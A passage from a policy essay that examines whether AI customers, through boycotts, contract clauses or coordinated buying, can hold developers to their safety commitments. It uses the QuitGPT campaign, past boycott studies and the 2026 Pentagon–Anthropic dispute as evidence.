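The two readings are partly compatible, because guild members had monopoly profits to lose if the guild expelled them. But if Ogilvie is right, an organisation strong enough to discipline buyers may use that power for its own benefit. A club of large AI customers might bargain for lower prices and not for public safety.

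### Consumers can leave easily, and businesses can't

The Hansa's merchants were protecting their own goods, but most AI customers would be protecting other people, since a skipped safety test usually leaves the product they pay for unchanged or gets it to them sooner. Customers also know much less about a broken safety commitment than a merchant knew about the loss of his own cargo.

A consumer can switch chatbots in a few minutes, so *c*, the cost of joining a boycott, is low. But losing one $20 subscription makes no difference to a large developer, and the customer can return just as quickly. The developer can also offer a free month to anyone who stays. If it is short of computing power, it may even be able to serve other customers with the capacity freed by those who leave.

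Large business customers have more power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has committed to huge cloud bills while its customers can leave at any time. This makes losing customers especially damaging. If a company has revenue of $100 billion and fixed costs of $95 billion, losing 10% of its revenue turns a $5 billion profit into a $5 billion loss.

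Customers can find it hard to switch developers even when their contracts let them leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note for investors, argues that companies have built Claude's coding tool so deeply into their software development and compliance systems that a rival model cannot easily replace it.

When businesses do consider switching, it is often to save money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on it in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential".

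Suppose a bank spends $20 million a year on a developer's models, and moving to a rival would cost it $5 million. The developer then skips a promised test, which adds one percentage point to the chance of a data leak that would cost the bank $100 million. This raises the bank's expected loss by $1 million, less than the cost of moving, so it stays. A rival that was 20% cheaper would save the bank $4 million a year and recover the cost of moving in 15 months. The bank's threat to leave is therefore much more credible over high prices than over a broken safety commitment.

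A bank could avoid the cost of switching by putting safety terms in its contract. The developer might promise to tell the bank if it released a model without the tests in its safety framework, and to refund three months' fees each time that happened. A court could enforce these terms, as it could a lender's safety clause, but the bank would have to give something up to get them, perhaps a discount, while everyone else benefited for free. The bank would also have most reason to insist on tests that protect its own data.

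If 50 large buyers all insisted on the same clause, each could bargain much harder. But nobody has the guild's power to penalise a buyer who gives up the clause for a discount. Rival companies are also wary of agreeing to boycott a supplier, because such agreements can be illegal under US competition law.

### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

The largest consumer protest against an AI developer so far is QuitGPT, a campaign in early 2026 urging people to cancel ChatGPT. Its early complaints were largely political. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* lists the use of tools built on ChatGPT-style models by agencies including US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and a broader unease about the values of OpenAI's leaders.

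The campaign grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network just after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) measured the reaction on US phones. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) and Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) report more of Sensor Tower's data.

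| What Sensor Tower measured | Change |
|---|---|
| People deleting the ChatGPT app, 28 February | Up 295% on the day before |
| Downloads of ChatGPT, 28 February | Down 13% on the day before |
| Downloads of ChatGPT, 1 March | Down a further 5% |
| Downloads of Claude, 27 February | Up 37% |
| Downloads of Claude, 28 February | Up 51% |
| People deleting ChatGPT, March | Up 413% on a year earlier |
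| People deleting ChatGPT, April | Up 132% on a year earlier |

These figures show a real reaction, but they are easy to misread. A 295% rise means that about four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, which could still be a small share of users, such as four in 10,000 instead of one. The comparisons with 2025 also exaggerate the campaign's effect if ChatGPT had more users in 2026. And deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

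The campaign's own numbers are much less reliable. According to Tom's Guide, organisers claimed that tens of thousands of people had signed up to quit, while the campaign's website gave the figure as 700,000. Even if 700,000 people had each cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, or about 0.6% of the roughly $30 billion it was aiming for in 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates that if 10 million people left but only 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, which over a year is less than half a percent of the target.

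OpenAI missed targets for users and revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Shopifreaks summarises. But the target of one billion weekly users was for the end of 2025, before the Pentagon deal, so the backlash can't have caused that miss.

Altman nevertheless called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", and in early March OpenAI added wording against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. This change let the company keep the contract. Employees, journalists and civil liberties groups were pressing for the same change, so it's impossible to say how much the cancellations contributed.

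The protest was only loosely about a safety commitment. Some critics thought OpenAI's agreement left room to cross the limits Altman had endorsed, and they came close to accusing the company of a breach. But many people were objecting to the Pentagon, the Trump administration or Altman himself, and the campaign did not accuse OpenAI of violating its Preparedness Framework.

Downloads of Claude jumped on 27 February, three days after Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. The customers who switched to Claude were rewarding Anthropic for a public stand against a government, and most had probably never heard of its safety framework. A developer could conclude that customers will notice a dramatic refusal but not a weaker promise about testing.

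### When companies give in to boycotts

OpenAI's response fits research on boycotts in other industries, where companies often concede mainly for reasons other than lost sales. In a 2008 study of boycotts that US newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005, the sociologist Brayden King found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and when their reputation or sales were already declining. The sample leaves out the many boycotts that newspapers ignored, which probably achieved less.

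Some boycotts hurt sales. In 2011 Israelis organised one on Facebook against the high price of cottage cheese, and manufacturers cut the price almost immediately. It was still low six years later. The economists Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated that without the price cut, demand would have been about 30% lower at the start of the boycott. They concluded that the companies also feared the boycott would spread to other products and the government would bring back price controls.

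Political boycotts can increase a company's sales. In 2020, calls to boycott the US food company Goya spread widely on social media after its head praised President Trump. The marketing researchers Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought its products, but that the increase disappeared within three weeks.

A boycott over a skipped safety test would lack most of the advantages the Israeli shoppers had. They could all see the price of cheese, they would all save money if it fell, and they could tell at once whether the companies had given in. AI customers would have to trust somebody's account of the test, and if they won, they might have to wait longer for a better model. Bad publicity could still worry a developer that feared a regulator or was about to sell shares. In that case, customers would matter mainly because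 their boycott showed politicians and investors that the public was paying attention.

### The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic

The most powerful customer to punish an AI developer did so because the developer kept a limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't enforce these bans technically or see how the military used its models, so it relied on the customer to keep to the contract. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

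That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

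Like a merchant guild, Hegseth threatened to punish other buyers if they kept trading with Anthropic, which ordinary AI customers cannot do. The judge called his order a "secondary boycott". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

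The immediate effect was smaller. Amodei said in March that the designation, as the department's letter described it, left the vast majority of customers unaffected, and later that month the court suspended the measures. The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic's models, and the department was slow to stop using Claude. In June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described it as still finishing the move in September. Meanwhile, according to news reports cited by the judge, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

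Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and contractors. The ruling permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

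On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would agree to the rehearing.

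The dispute is good evidence that a limit can constrain a developer, because Anthropic kept its limits even though doing so put billions of dollars at risk. But the threat of customers punishing it for giving in can't explain why, since the biggest threat it faced was punishment for refusing, and consumers rewarded it mostly after the refusal. Amodei and his colleagues may have believed in the limits. They may also have expected that giving in would lose them the trust of their staff, some of whom had joined because of such principles.

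An ordinary company can cancel its own contract with a developer, but unlike the Pentagon, it cannot order thousands of others to do the same. Even without such an order, fear of the government can change what customers do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that its fight with the government might lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. A bank that demands such protection is protecting itself in case the developer refuses the government, rather than asking the developer to keep its safety commitments.

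The guild model fits this dispute better if the developers are the merchants and the government is the ruler. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. Bruges had made the same kind of offer to Cologne, but Cologne belonged to a league that would have expelled it for accepting. Employees at Google and OpenAI had urged their leaders to resist the department together, but AI developers have no league that could penalise a member for taking the contract.
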